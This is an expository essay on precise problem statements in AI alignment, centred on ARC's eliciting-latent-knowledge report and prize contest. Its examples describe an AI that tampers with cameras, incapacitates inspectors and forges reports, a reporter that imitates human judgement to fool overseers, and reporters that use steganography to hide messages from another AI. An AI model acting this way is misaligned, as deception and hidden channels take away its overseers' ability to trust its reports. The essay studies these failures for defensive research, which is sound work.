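# Precise problem statements as a research output in AI alignment

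## What is a precise problem statement, and why might it count as a result?

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend for them. Some of this research is experimental. Researchers train a model, change something about the training, and measure whether the model behaves better. Conceptual alignment research instead proceeds mainly by argument, definition and mathematics. Conceptual researchers sometimes offer, as their main product, a careful statement of a problem that no one knows how to solve. The best-known case is the 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit. When ARC announced the report, it described the main contribution as a set of possible approaches and a more precise discussion of why the problem seems difficult and important.

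Conceptual alignment researchers often have little to deliver at the end of a grant except an unsolved problem, because nobody can directly measure what they care about. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) defines the alignment problem as the gap between the true objective and the proxy from which a model learns, and treats mathematics as an exception. Someone who wants a proof of a precisely stated theorem and has a sound proof checker can reward exactly what they want. Alignment has no such checker. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), written at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that the true test would be whether a deployed model takes a misaligned action, and nobody can safely deploy a dangerous model to find out. Researchers instead study stand-ins, such as weaker models or tests of honesty, and then have to judge how informative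 these are.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defined conceptual research as work that evaluators can't check with strong empirical feedback or formal methods, so they can only think and argue about it. His examples include eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Relativity does not count under this definition, since physicists could test it. Carlsmith considers the human record of judging conceptual work weak, and cites the stubborn disagreements in philosophy and futurism. Journals have not solved this evaluation problem. In *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* (2021), the researcher adamShimi complained that machine-learning conferences and journals almost never published conceptual alignment research outside workshops.

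A crisp problem statement, meaning one precise enough that informed people usually agree whether a proposed answer succeeds, might improve on this. Some of the old difficulty remains, because people can agree about every answer and still disagree about whether the question was worth asking.

### The parts of a statement

A full problem statement describes a setting: what sort of AI system exists, what it can do, and what its overseers can see. It also fixes the permitted means, such as how much computation or human labour a solver may use, and gives a success condition. A separate failure condition settles whether one far-fetched counterexample is enough to reject a proposal or whether the proposal only has to work most of the time. People who have not settled this will misunderstand each other for months. Finally, the statement gives a reason to care, which connects the technical question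 to the worry behind it.

Several similar kinds of text lack some features of a precise problem statement. A research agenda lists directions and gives reasons for pursuing them. Anthropic, an AI developer, produced one in 2025 by asking members of its Alignment Science team to describe open problems or directions they thought were important, then sorting the replies into categories. An agenda gives newcomers somewhere to start, but it usually doesn't specify when a direction would be finished. A definition fixes the meaning of a term but doesn't set a task. A theorem already has a proof, so its question is settled. Conjectures are closer to problem statements because they are exact claims that await proof or refutation, but a problem statement can also ask for a method or a construction.

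### Hilbert and Ackermann's decision problem

In a 1928 logic textbook, the mathematicians David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a procedure that would decide, for any formula of the functional calculus and in finitely many operations, whether the formula is universally valid. The functional calculus, now called first-order logic, is a formal language for claims that all or some objects have certain properties or relations. A formula is universally valid if it is true whatever objects and properties one reads into it. For example, "Every x either is F or is not F" is universally valid, while "Some x is F" is only satisfiable, meaning that at least one reading makes it true.

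Jack Copeland explains the reasons for seeking a decision procedure in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rise and Fall of the Entscheidungsproblem* ("Entscheidungsproblem" is German for "decision problem"). Such a procedure, extended to a richer logic, would in principle let mathematicians determine whether any given proposition was provable. They could also use it to check a system for consistency, by testing whether both a statement and its negation were provable in it. Paradoxes in set theory had made consistency checks urgent.

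The question had a setting, a success condition and a reason to care, but the permitted means were unclear because nobody had defined "procedure". Anyone who found a method could still write it out, and colleagues would see that following it took no ingenuity. Leopold Löwenheim found a method for formulas containing only one-place predicates, and Paul Bernays and Moses Schönfinkel found one for formulas with at most two variables. Proving that no method exists was harder without a definition, because such a proof has to cover every possible method, including those nobody has thought of. John von Neumann suspected in the 1920s that the problem had no solution, but he admitted that he had no idea how to prove it.

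Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each supplied the missing definition in 1936. Turing's *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* describes a machine with a finite number of internal states and a tape divided into squares. At each step, the machine's state and the symbol on the square it is scanning determine whether it writes or erases a symbol, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state it enters next. Turing argued, partly from the limits of human memory, that these operations include all those that people use to compute a number.

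Turing then argued by reduction, first showing that no machine can determine, for every machine, whether it will ever print a 0. For each machine, he constructed a formula of the functional calculus that is provable exactly when the machine ever prints a 0. A general method for deciding provability would therefore also decide which machines ever print a 0, which is impossible. Kurt Gödel had already proved that every universally valid formula is provable, so Turing's result also answers the question as Hilbert and Ackermann had worded it. Church reached the same conclusion from a very different definition, and Turing sketched a proof that the two definitions are equivalent. Nobody can prove that a formal definition matches an informal idea such as "procedure", but the equivalence of two such different definitions is fair evidence that these do.

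Several mathematicians had predicted the outcome. Hermann Weyl wrote in 1927 that nobody would ever find such a method, and G. H. Hardy told an audience in Cambridge much the same a year later. Their predictions were right but did not settle the question. Church and Turing were answering a precise question, so their negative answer was a definite result, and it applied at once to every system that contains the functional calculus, including arithmetic. The exact wording also kept the question separate from related ones. Gödel had shown in 1931 that some propositions in a particular formal system are neither provable nor refutable, which might seem to end Hilbert's hopes. Turing explained that his own result was different, because it showed that no general method can tell whether a formula is provable. If the question had been "can we mechanise mathematics?", many people might have taken Gödel's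 theorem as the answer and stopped working on it.

Even with the problem stated precisely, more than three decades passed before Martin Davis noticed that Gödel's theorem sufficed to prove the undecidability of the functional calculus, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The example is also a favorable one for problem statements, because a mathematical problem can't misdescribe the outside world, and this problem's one undefined notion turned out to have a definition that almost everyone could accept. It is far from obvious that "what the user intended" or "what the model knows" will turn out to have such a definition.

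### What structure adds and what it can lose

*The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), by Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, calls a problem well structured to the extent that it has certain features. The main one is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution and a mechanical way to apply it. The solver must also be able to represent the starting point, the goal and every state in between. If the problem involves acting on the world, the representation must accurately reflect the relevant laws of nature. A problem that lacks any of these features is ill structured. Simon's example is designing a house. The architect starts with no test for a good design and no complete list of possible materials, which could even include ice, and can't tell from the drawings that the roof will leak.

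Simon saw no sharp boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems. Even the search for a proof in formal logic does not meet his strictest definition of a well-structured problem, because the solver may bring in ideas from outside the original framework. In his view, the problems people meet in the world are ill-structured and become well structured only when someone prepares them for a solver. He granted that much of the effort goes into this preparation and only a fraction into solving the prepared problem. If that is right, someone who has done the preparation has done a real share of the work, even with no solution in sight. Simon did not think preparation was all of the work. He and Allen Newell observed that if it were, a person given a series of similar tasks would find only the first one a problem.

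Simon's remarks on chess show what can be lost when a problem is made well structured. The best move is well defined in principle, but finding it takes far too much computation, so a chess program maximises an approximate score. Maximising that score is a well-structured problem, but in 1973 a move that scored well could still be a long way from winning the real game. An architect can likewise separate heating, roofing and plumbing into well-structured problems, but Simon warned that the designer is then likely to neglect the connections between them, and a later decision can undo an earlier one without anyone noticing.

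Alignment researchers had similar trouble when they first tried to write down problems for others to solve. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) argued that discussing extreme scenarios led to imprecise speculation. It offered five problems "ready for experimentation today", illustrated with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. One problem was avoiding side effects. A robot rewarded only for moving a box will probably knock over a vase in its path. Penalising the robot for any difference between the room's current and initial states would discourage this, but the robot would also resist changes that other people make. It works better to penalise differences from what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but this fails when the robot is carrying something heavy and doing nothing means dropping it.

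Amodei and colleagues acknowledged that they were still trying to define the question for this problem. They had a setting and vivid examples of failure but no agreed criterion for success, which makes the list closer to an agenda. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) discusses the list alongside a 2022 list by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who widened the scope to include monitoring AI systems and the larger context in which they are used. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of the five definitions with real cases and looks for what the framework missed.

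### Why pay for one

The practical argument for funding precise problem statements begins with the fact that they let more people contribute. Turing worked on Hilbert's decision problem as a young mathematician in Cambridge, outside Hilbert's circle in Göttingen. Max Newman had lectured on the problem in Cambridge in 1935, and Turing could refer his readers to a textbook for its formulation. In alignment, where few people have the background to follow the informal debates, a self-contained question could draw in complexity theorists or statisticians who have never read them. AISI hopes for something similar. In *Computational Complexity Theory*, a page of its research agenda, it recalls how much the concept of entropy did for information theory, and suspects that formalising other intuitive concepts could make intractable problems in AI security approachable. This is only a suspicion, but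 it is reasonable enough to justify some funding.

A precise statement also lets people recognise failure. Löwenheim's method worked for one-place predicates, and nobody had to argue about whether it solved the full problem. Informal work rarely gets such a clear result. In the LessWrong discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, one commenter remarked that bad philosophical ideas live forever, while bad scientific ones can die because scientists can keep piling up evidence until the doubters give in. Another noted that a reader can usually confirm a gap in an argument once somebody points to it, but cannot confirm that there are no gaps. Clear success and failure conditions do not remove that difficulty, but they help a critic know what a gap would look like. They also help people divide the work. Ackermann, Gödel, Herbrand and others each took a class of formulas with a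 particular pattern of "all" and "some", and their results fitted together because everyone was working on the same problem.

The general doubt about precise problem statements is that they leave out the hard part, because people tend to formalise first whatever is easiest to formalise. For example, alignment is usually described as making AI systems act in accordance with human intentions or values, and *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that this leaves open whose values count. A precise statement may avoid that question by assuming, say, a single user with settled wishes. People who work on the problem then inherit the assumption, and some will forget that anyone made it. adamShimi argued in a comment that a formalism seems so much more serious and research-like than the fuzzy intuition beneath it that people lose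 sight of the intuition, which was what they cared about. He advised people to value clearing up confusion and to treat mathematics as a tool for doing so.

To be worth having, a problem statement should be faithful, tractable and important as well as precise. It is faithful if its solution, or a proof that it has none, would tell us something about the worry that prompted it. It is tractable if capable people can expect to make progress with reasonable effort. It is important if a solution would noticeably improve the prospects of safe AI. A statement can have one of these qualities and lack another, and even experts misjudge them. In 1931, for example, von Neumann called the decision problem "far too difficult", five years before Church and Turing settled it.

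## What problem does the ELK report state?

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, ask how people could train an AI model to tell them things it has worked out but they can't check. The knowledge is "latent" because it is inside the model but does not show in what people observe. Christiano and Xu worked at ARC, and Cotra at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. They explain the problem through a story about a diamond.

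### The SmartVault

The SmartVault is an imaginary building that uses sensors and moving equipment to protect a diamond from thieves. Its owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to use all the equipment to stop a sophisticated robbery, so an AI system runs it.

The main part of this system is a trained model called the predictor. Given the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, it predicts the video that the camera would record next. People watch predicted videos and judge how good they look, and another model learns to imitate their judgements. The system then searches through many action sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video that model rates highest. People don't have to understand the actions, which may be far too complicated to follow, as long as they can recognise a good outcome on screen.

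However, the predicted video can look perfect even if the diamond is gone. Some action sequence might lead to a thief swapping the diamond for a fake, or to a camera that shows a diamond whatever happens, and nothing in the search rules out such sequences. Yet the predictor must represent the tampering in some way, because it correctly predicted what the camera would show after the camera stopped showing the real room.

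Christiano and colleagues think adding more sensors is sensible but not enough. A capable system might fool all of them, and the owner would have to keep buying equipment to protect the diamond from the system meant to guard it. Even a human inspector is just another sensor, and in the worst case the system incapacitates the inspector and writes the inspection report itself. People could refuse to build systems that choose incomprehensible plans, but if such systems work very well, somebody will probably build one anyway. Christiano and colleagues would rather ask the predictor whether the diamond is still in the room. If the honest answer is no, people can reject the plan without learning how the theft works.

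### A reporter trained on easy questions

The obvious way to get answers is to add a reporter, a component that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions about it. People can train the reporter on cases they understand. For example, they could let a weak AI run the vault, so that any tampering is clumsy and visible, and label the right answers themselves. They could then reasonably hope that the reporter will keep answering truthfully in harder cases, since the predictor has already computed what is going on and the reporter may only need to translate that into words.

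To show how the strategy could fail, the ELK report assumes that the predictor and the humans both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows, with a rule for how likely each variable's values are, given the values of the variables that point to it. Inference means fixing some variables, such as the actions and the first part of the video, and calculating how likely the various values of the others are. Both nets contain the actions and the video, but the variables in between can be completely different.

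In "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", the desired reporter is the direct translator, which converts the predictor's variables into human ones. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each position (x, y, z), while the humans have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". The direct translator finds the position where the predictor places the diamond and picks the matching human value. The feared reporter is the human simulator, which takes only the actions and the video, including the predicted part, and works out what a person would conclude from them.

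| Case | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Human label in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clumsy, visible theft | No | No | No |
| Theft hidden by a tampered camera | No | Yes | None, because people can't judge such cases |

Training reduces the loss, which here measures how far the reporter's answers are from the human labels. If what people believe is true in every labelled case, both reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model step by step to lower its loss, might then find either one. If people mislabel even a few cases, the human simulator copies the mistakes and gets a lower loss than the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues mostly assume perfect labels anyway, because they see several promising ways to reduce errors and because the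 two reporters still have the same loss when there are no errors.

### The builder–breaker game

The ELK report describes this exchange as one round of a game. A builder proposes a training strategy, and a breaker describes a test case where it might fail. The builder says what the reporter should do in that case, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that training might produce instead. The builder can still argue that the case is implausible, or keep asking for more detail until a contradiction turns up. If the breaker's case survives, the builder needs a new strategy. The game could end with a strategy that works on paper and is ready for experiments, or with a test case that defeats every strategy anyone can think of and makes people doubt that ELK is possible. ARC later invited outsiders to propose strategies in a prize contest.

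The ELK report acknowledges that real neural networks are much messier than a Bayes net, but a builder can't use this as a defence. Under the report's worst-case standard, a strategy fails if it fails in any consistent and physically possible case, however unlikely. The report also expresses doubt that messiness would make honesty easier to train. A realistic predictor probably does something like inference in a Bayes net alongside much else, and it would be strange if a reporter worked for complicated predictors but not for this simple one.

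The report's main reason for such a strict standard is fear of running out of time. A method that relies on people outsmarting AI systems may stop working soon after the systems overtake them, perhaps with little warning. The other reason is that researchers can test many strategies on paper against simple cases in the time it would take to run one experiment. Christiano made a similar argument in an earlier post, *My research methodology*, noting that it is often easier to think of one story about how an algorithm fails than to find out how it behaves in practice.

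Deciding which stories are possible takes judgement. In the same post, Christiano imagined an AI that predicts everything by simulating the world at the level of atoms. He then noticed a contradiction, because the computer would have to run a detailed simulation of itself. The difficulty returned when he supposed instead that the AI uses a simplified model that is still lower-level than people's, or just alien to them. In the comments, the researcher Rohin Shah asked how compelling a failure story has to be. Christiano replied that he treats a story as plausible until it is proven implausible.

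Christiano and colleagues ignore some counterexamples in ELK because they expect ordinary methods of keeping models simple to deal with them. For example, a reporter could learn to answer correctly except in 2022, when it says "banana". *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, a later post about the builder/breaker method, therefore slightly overstates the rule when it says that any counterexample counts, no matter how improbable. The assumption of perfect labels creates another exception to the failure condition, and a newcomer has to find some of these exceptions in footnotes.

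The players can also leave steps informal. A builder may start with a vague idea that covers many strategies, and the breaker tries to defeat them all at once. If the breaker can't, the builder adds detail, which makes the breaker's job easier. Either side must be able to add precision when it matters, much as a mathematician may skip steps in a proof that she could write out in full. If nobody can make a vague counterexample precise, the authors take it as a sign that they have trusted their intuitions too far.

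### From better data to ontology identification

In the next rounds, the builder looks for training data that the human simulator would get wrong. One idea is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool the other people watching, and then label what actually happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred software weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the answer wrong and is penalized in training. The breaker replies with a reporter that imitates an ideally careful observer, who checks all hundred. This reporter matches every label but still misses an attack based on physics that no human understands.

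The builder then suggests that AI assistants could teach people the missing physics. The breaker answers that gradient descent may need far fewer resources to acquire some knowledge than any process that people can follow. Predicting how a protein folds, for example, may take far less computation than explaining why it folds that way. If resources allow people to learn only part of the explanation, the human simulator can imitate people who have learned that part.

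Finally, the builder proposes searching directly for the change to the humans' Bayes net that would let them predict best. In the worst case, the best net has no variable for "diamond" or "robber". People who adopted it could predict the video very well and still be unable to tell whether the diamond was in the room.

This leads to the problem of ontology identification, which is to find how the AI's concepts correspond to human ones. An ontology is the set of concepts that a person or model uses to describe the world. ARC called this problem the core difficulty when it announced the report. Christiano and colleagues worry more about models whose internal workings don't resemble any concept a person would recognise than about the usual example, an AI that represents the world as atoms while people think in solid objects. They consider such a tidy mismatch unlikely. Ontology identification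 is the special case of ELK in which the predictor just does inference in some probabilistic model of the world. ELK also covers predictors that do more complicated things, such as training smaller models of their own.

Since data alone did not separate the two reporters, the builder tries penalising how a reporter works internally. The direct translator is like a dictionary, while the human simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning, so a penalty on complexity ought to favour the translator. But the dictionary may get longer as the predictor's net grows, while the human model stays the same size. The penalty would then favour the human simulator once the predictor is big enough.

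Checking a reporter's answers against each other looks more promising. Suppose an innocent-looking action, such as repeatedly reading one location in memory, gives a 49% chance of camera tampering and a 1% chance that the diamond is protected. The predictor then expects a reassuring video about half the time. People don't understand the action and think both explanations equally unlikely, so they split their belief evenly when they see a reassuring video. The human simulator therefore reports about a 25% chance of tampering and a 25% chance that the diamond is safe, but almost never both together, although two unrelated events would coincide about 6% of the time. The direct translator reports 49% and 1% and shows no such pattern. The breaker responds with a reporter that starts from the human simulator's answers and adjusts them to hide the pattern. The ELK report concludes that this would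 probably work but calls its own argument far from watertight.

### The statement in symbols

An appendix to the ELK report restates the problem without the vault. It starts with an "unaligned benchmark", an AI system that someone would build if they did not care about honesty. The system consists of an architecture Mθ with adjustable parameters θ, a loss L(Mθ), and an optimisation algorithm that finds parameters θ\* with a low loss. The loss might reward predicting videos, predicting how people label images, or acting well in a real environment.

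The solver must supply two things. One is a modified architecture M⁺θ with the same inputs and outputs, except that after producing its other outputs it can also answer a question Q in natural language. The other is a modified training procedure that uses a similar amount of computation. This procedure might minimise a new loss L⁺, or it might first train the benchmark and then adjust it. If training ends with parameters θ⁺, the solution succeeds when:

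1. M⁺θ⁺ runs in about the same time as the benchmark Mθ\*.
2. When nobody asks it a question, its loss L(M⁺θ⁺) is similar to L(Mθ\*).
3. When somebody asks Q, it gives an answer A that it does not unambiguously "know" is worse than some other answer A′.

The limits on computation decide some of the rounds above. With an unlimited budget, AI assistants might be able to teach people everything the predictor had learned, and the breaker's objection about the computation required would disappear. The ELK report doesn't quantify "similar", though a footnote says the extra computation should ideally grow more slowly than the computation used by the benchmark. The third condition allows a model to be wrong about things it doesn't know. It only forbids the model from giving an answer when it clearly knows a better one.

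This problem statement is nearly complete. It gives a setting, permitted means, a success condition and, through the worst-case standard, a failure condition. The reasons to care are the tampering story and a wider plan for alignment that a solution might serve. The remaining weak point is the word "know".

### Managing without a definition of knowledge

Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge and don't expect one before somebody solves the problem. They offer instead a list of features that would together make a counterexample convincing. Let Q be "Is the diamond in the room?" and suppose that the model answers "yes" (A) when the right answer is "no" (A′). The case is convincing if:

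- The question is plainly about something in the outside world, here the diamond's location, and it was also plainly about that in the relevant training examples.
- The two answers are very different.
- The diamond's location has observable effects, and people roughly understand them.
- The model understands everything relevant about how people use the words, and it answers correctly when people can work out the location for themselves.
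- The location matters for the model's original task, so the best output depends on it.
- Some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the location, and this tracking helps cause the model's low loss.
- Because of that same feature, the model's output in this particular case scores much better in the real world, where the diamond is gone, than it would if the diamond were there.

The later items are harder to apply than the earlier ones, because they concern causes inside the model and what would have happened in a different world. The ELK report says it has no way to test these for an arbitrary model. It also doesn't treat the list as a definition, because a model might know something without meeting every condition, and a builder may argue that a model meets them all without really knowing. People use their judgement to settle such disputes.

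The ELK report also limits the problem to straightforward questions, and calls this the "narrow" version of ELK. Suppose an AI thinks in terms of changing physical fields, and someone asks it whether a chair is the same one as a minute ago. If nothing has happened to the chair, the AI should say yes. If someone has secretly replaced it with a copy, the AI would clearly be wrong to say that the chair looks the same because nothing happened to it. But suppose people believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, and the AI knows about viruses. A question about miasma may have no clear answer, so the report would never count a failure on it as a compelling counterexample.

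### The Game of Life example

The ELK report says its authors could be more precise on demand, and it is most precise in an example that uses Conway's Game of Life. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are, and all other cells die or stay dead. In the example, this grid is the whole physical world. Its human inhabitants can't see individual cells, only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000.

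The predictor starts with a probability for every history of the grid's cells that obeys the rules, discards the histories that don't fit the counts observed so far, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one. The humans think in terms of objects instead. They know, for instance, a type of object called D, which has size 5 and moves diagonally, so a D at position (4, 10) at step 30 should be at (5, 11) by step 34. They describe confusing patterns simply as "active" or "stable". They make inferences the same way as the predictor, but over histories of objects.

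Each type of object is in fact a particular pattern of cells. Now suppose that someone asks for the probability that a D is at a certain place and time. Let P(c) be the predictor's probability for cell history c, and let H(h | c) be the probability that humans would give to object history h after seeing the counts that c produces. A square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The two reporters answer:

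- Direct translator: Σ_c P(c) × [c has D's cell pattern at that place and time]
- Human simulator: Σ_c P(c) × Σ_h H(h | c) × [h has a D at that place and time]

The formulas use the same predictor but test for different things. If an arrangement of cells other than a D produced the counts that people associate with a D, the human simulator would report a D and the direct translator would not.

The example also makes the argument about penalties more precise. The direct translator has to store the cell pattern of each object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells. The human simulator has to store how objects behave, and the ELK report expects this to grow more slowly. Running time should follow the same pattern, because the translator must compare every cell, while humans who live among larger objects would use coarser observations. If the objects are large enough, the human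 simulator may be both shorter and faster, and a penalty on either length or time would select it. The report assumes these growth rates without proving them, but it states them explicitly enough for a reader to challenge them.

Readers can judge this example without a theory of knowledge because it specifies which cell pattern corresponds to each object. In a real neural network, that correspondence is unknown, and the problem is to find it.

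### Is the missing definition a gap?

In *My research methodology*, Christiano defends working without definitions by pointing to cryptography. He says early cryptographers could only tell stories about how someone might learn something about a secret. These stories gradually led to definitions such as semantic security, which roughly means that an encrypted message gives an eavesdropper no useful information about its contents. He concedes that most of theoretical computer science passes through this informal stage quickly. This example shows that informal work can lead to definitions, but he chose a field where it did.

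A better test came in 2026, when Friedl, Ward and colleagues tried to formalize ELK in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They use causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with added variables for an AI's decisions and its training reward, and they separate the true model of the environment from the AI's own model of it. An answer y to a question about a variable Y is honest if, given what the AI observes, its own model assigns no other value of Y a higher probability. This definition replaces the vague word "know" with a calculation. They also say the 2021 report didn't specify whose knowledge is latent, and they define a latent fact as one hidden from whoever is asking.

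With these definitions, Friedl and colleagues prove two results about an evaluator who rewards answers during training. First, suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other conditions. A training strategy that does not distinguish between AI systems that do equally well in training may then produce a system that imitates the evaluator rather than answering honestly. Second, if the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training, every system that performs optimally under all conditions will imitate the evaluator. These theorems are essentially formal versions of the 2021 counterexample to the baseline strategy and the remark about mislabelled data. They do not rule out strategies that look inside the model, which Christiano and colleagues already thought necessary.

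For their formal definition of ELK, Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI's model has the same variables as the real environment, and that every question refers unambiguously to one of them. They acknowledge that this sets aside ontology identification, and they ask what would count as an honest answer to a question about something with no counterpart in the AI's model. Their definition also omits the limit on computation. The formal version therefore covers the part of the problem where people already agreed about what had gone wrong.

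On this evidence, postponing the definition was sound for rejecting strategies. The theorems confirmed the informal verdict on the baseline, and researchers have used the distinction between the two reporters without a definition. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), for instance, uses it to explain a new training method. But the lack of a definition is a problem when someone wants to accept a strategy. Hilbert and Ackermann's problem needed a definition of "procedure" only for the negative proof. In ELK, a breaker can recognise a clear failure without a definition, but proving that a strategy always works requires saying what the model knows in every case, even when its concepts are unlike ours. Proving that no strategy works would also require a definition. Christiano and colleagues would count a strategy whose only possible failures are debatable as significant progress, which is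 fair, but not everyone would have to accept it as a solution.

### What the authors claimed as new

Christiano and colleagues write that readers who find ELK important should give significant credit to researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation that was interested in ontology identification long before they were. The earliest write-up they know of is *Ontological crises in artificial agents' value systems*, and they think a counterexample much like their own defeats the solution proposed there. They regard John Wentworth's "pointers problem", the question of what in the world corresponds to the variables in an agent's model, as essentially equivalent to ontology identification. They also credit Eliezer Yudkowsky, a MIRI researcher, with essentially the same counterexample as the human simulator.

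The greater precision claimed in the ELK report comes partly from two changes. The report restricts the problem to straightforward questions, whereas earlier writers had often emphasised strange border cases. It also ties the problem to models trained by gradient descent, so one can propose a specific loss or penalty and argue about what it would produce. The report calls this second change mostly a difference of framing, which seems too modest because the argument about identical training loss depends on it.

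Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered calling the report "narrow ontology identification". They chose the broader problem partly because they found ontology identification very hard to state precisely, since nobody has a clear test for whether a trained model is just doing inference in a model of the world or something more complicated. They acknowledge that a solution to ELK probably has to overcome many other difficulties as well, and that the narrower problem might have been more productive to work on.

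## What did the ELK prize reveal about the statement?

About three weeks after publishing the ELK report, ARC offered prizes to anyone who suggested a promising strategy. Outsiders had six weeks to enter, and their entries would show whether they could work from the written problem.

*Prizes for ELK proposals* (2022) offered at least $5,000 for any strategy that handled every counterexample ARC had described so far, even if it did not solve ELK. The breaker in ARC's builder–breaker game would then need a new counterexample to defeat it. The top prize of $50,000 was for a strategy that ARC hadn't considered and that either seemed promising enough or took a new idea to break. Intermediate prizes could go to promising ideas that ARC already knew about, or to entries that clarified the problem. ARC admitted that the "rules of the game" were not fully precise and said it would award prizes at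 its discretion. It also offered to answer any question, however basic, and to tell people who emailed an outline whether they were on track.

ARC made its standard concrete by listing nine features of a hard case. For example, the human simulator may need arbitrarily less computation than the direct translator, and after some kinds of tampering no further action would reveal that anything is wrong. A strategy had to work in a world with all nine features, unless the entrant could argue that some of them were impossible or contradicted each other.

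Some of these features came from ARC's replies to early outside proposals. One suggestion was to have another AI look for experiments that would expose tampering. ARC objected in *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* (2021) that this AI could make any vault look suspicious by tampering with it from scratch. One could instead count the steps needed to make a vault look suspicious, and hope that exposing existing tampering takes fewer steps than tampering from scratch. But suppose that 10N + 100 steps of tampering take N steps to undo. An AI that tampers for 200 steps is easy to catch, because its tampering can be undone in 10 steps. After 2,100 steps of tampering, undoing it takes 200 steps, while tampering with an honest vault can take little more than 100. The heavily corrupted vault would then look safer than an untouched one. ARC claimed only that such a case was possible, and left the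 builder to show that it wasn't.

### The entrants and the awards

In the first round, ARC evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 (ARC, *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, 2022). By the end it had received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000 (ARC, *ELK prize results*, 2022). The 32 prizes averaged about $7,800, and nobody won $50,000.

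Some of the successful entrants already knew ARC's work. ARC thanked Carl Shulman and Holden Karnofsky for helpful discussions when it announced the ELK report, and both later had successful entries. Karnofsky sat on ARC's board, which made him ineligible for the $15,000 he would otherwise have won in the first round. By his own account he had next to no formal technical education, but he had talked about AI safety at length with Christiano. In *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* (2022), he wrote that the contest existed mostly to find people ARC might hire. By contrast, one person who received an early award had been on the forum LessWrong for about a month. The contest therefore only partly tested whether strangers could use the written problem, though some evidently could.

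### A reporter that another AI can use

When a theft is hidden from the camera, only the direct translator's answers change, so some entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. But a bad reporter can earn this reward by using that state as a random seed to choose a situation that a person would consider compatible with the video, and then describing that situation. ARC had already listed this counterexample, so the best entries of this type received honourable mentions.

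Sixteen of the successful entrants tried to reward useful information instead. In the most common version, a second AI tries to reconstruct the predictor's activations, meaning the numbers inside its network, from the reporter's answers. The reporter gets a reward when the second AI succeeds. Random guesses carry some information about the predictor's state, but a second AI with limited computing power would struggle to extract it. An honest description of what the predictor has worked out should be much easier to use.

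The counterexample is steganography, which means hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one. "The diamond is in the room" and "The room contains the diamond" mean the same thing to a person, but the reporter could use the choice between them to tell the second AI something else. It could also encode a message in arbitrary answers to questions that people can't check. ARC thought such channels were essentially always available, so a proposal that steganography defeated earned only an honourable mention.

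Better entries closed these channels by allowing only a few answers and requiring them to be consistent with each other. The breaker then needed a more elaborate code, in which the reporter describes a complete and consistent world but chooses that world according to the message it is sending. For example, it could encode information in what it says about the far side of the moon. An entrant can easily forbid irrelevant questions like this, but the video also doesn't show whether someone has tampered with the camera, so the reporter could use its answer to that question as part of the code. ARC considered it a substantial extra assumption that a reporter could do this efficiently, and gave these proposals prizes.

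In *ELK contest submission* (2022), Varma and Kumar, with Victoria Krakovna, described one of the winning proposals. It would force the predictor to get its information by questioning the reporter, so that a reporter that only imitated people would make the video predictions worse. They themselves listed steganography as a weakness and suggested penalising long or unusually variable answers. When a commenter pressed them, they agreed that this would deal with simple codes but not the general problem.

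Whether a prize was $1,000 or at least $5,000 depended on how pessimistic an assumption the breaker had to make. Under the worst-case standard, the degree of pessimism doesn't matter. ARC needed a finer scale to award prizes, and the written problem didn't include one.

### A continuous reporter

Sam Marks, who won $20,000 in the first round, was the only prize-winner listed for a quite different idea. It involves a series of robberies in which the thief puts a screen showing a fake room in front of the camera. The thief takes one second to raise the screen on the first attempt and halves the time on each later attempt. On the tenth, the screen goes up between two frames, so nothing suspicious appears on the video. The direct translator gives almost the same answer for the ninth and tenth attempts, because almost the same thing happened. The human simulator reports that the diamond is gone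 in the first nine attempts but safe in the tenth.

It seems natural to penalise a reporter when its answers change a lot although the world has changed only a little, but this could favour the human simulator over the direct translator. The penalty needs a measure of how much the world has changed, and the obvious one is how much the predictor's activations have changed. ARC replied that the predictor might store its knowledge as a list of sentences, where inserting the word "not" barely alters the list but can enormously change the world it describes. With such a predictor, the direct translator's answers would change abruptly after small changes in activations, and the human simulator's might well change more smoothly.

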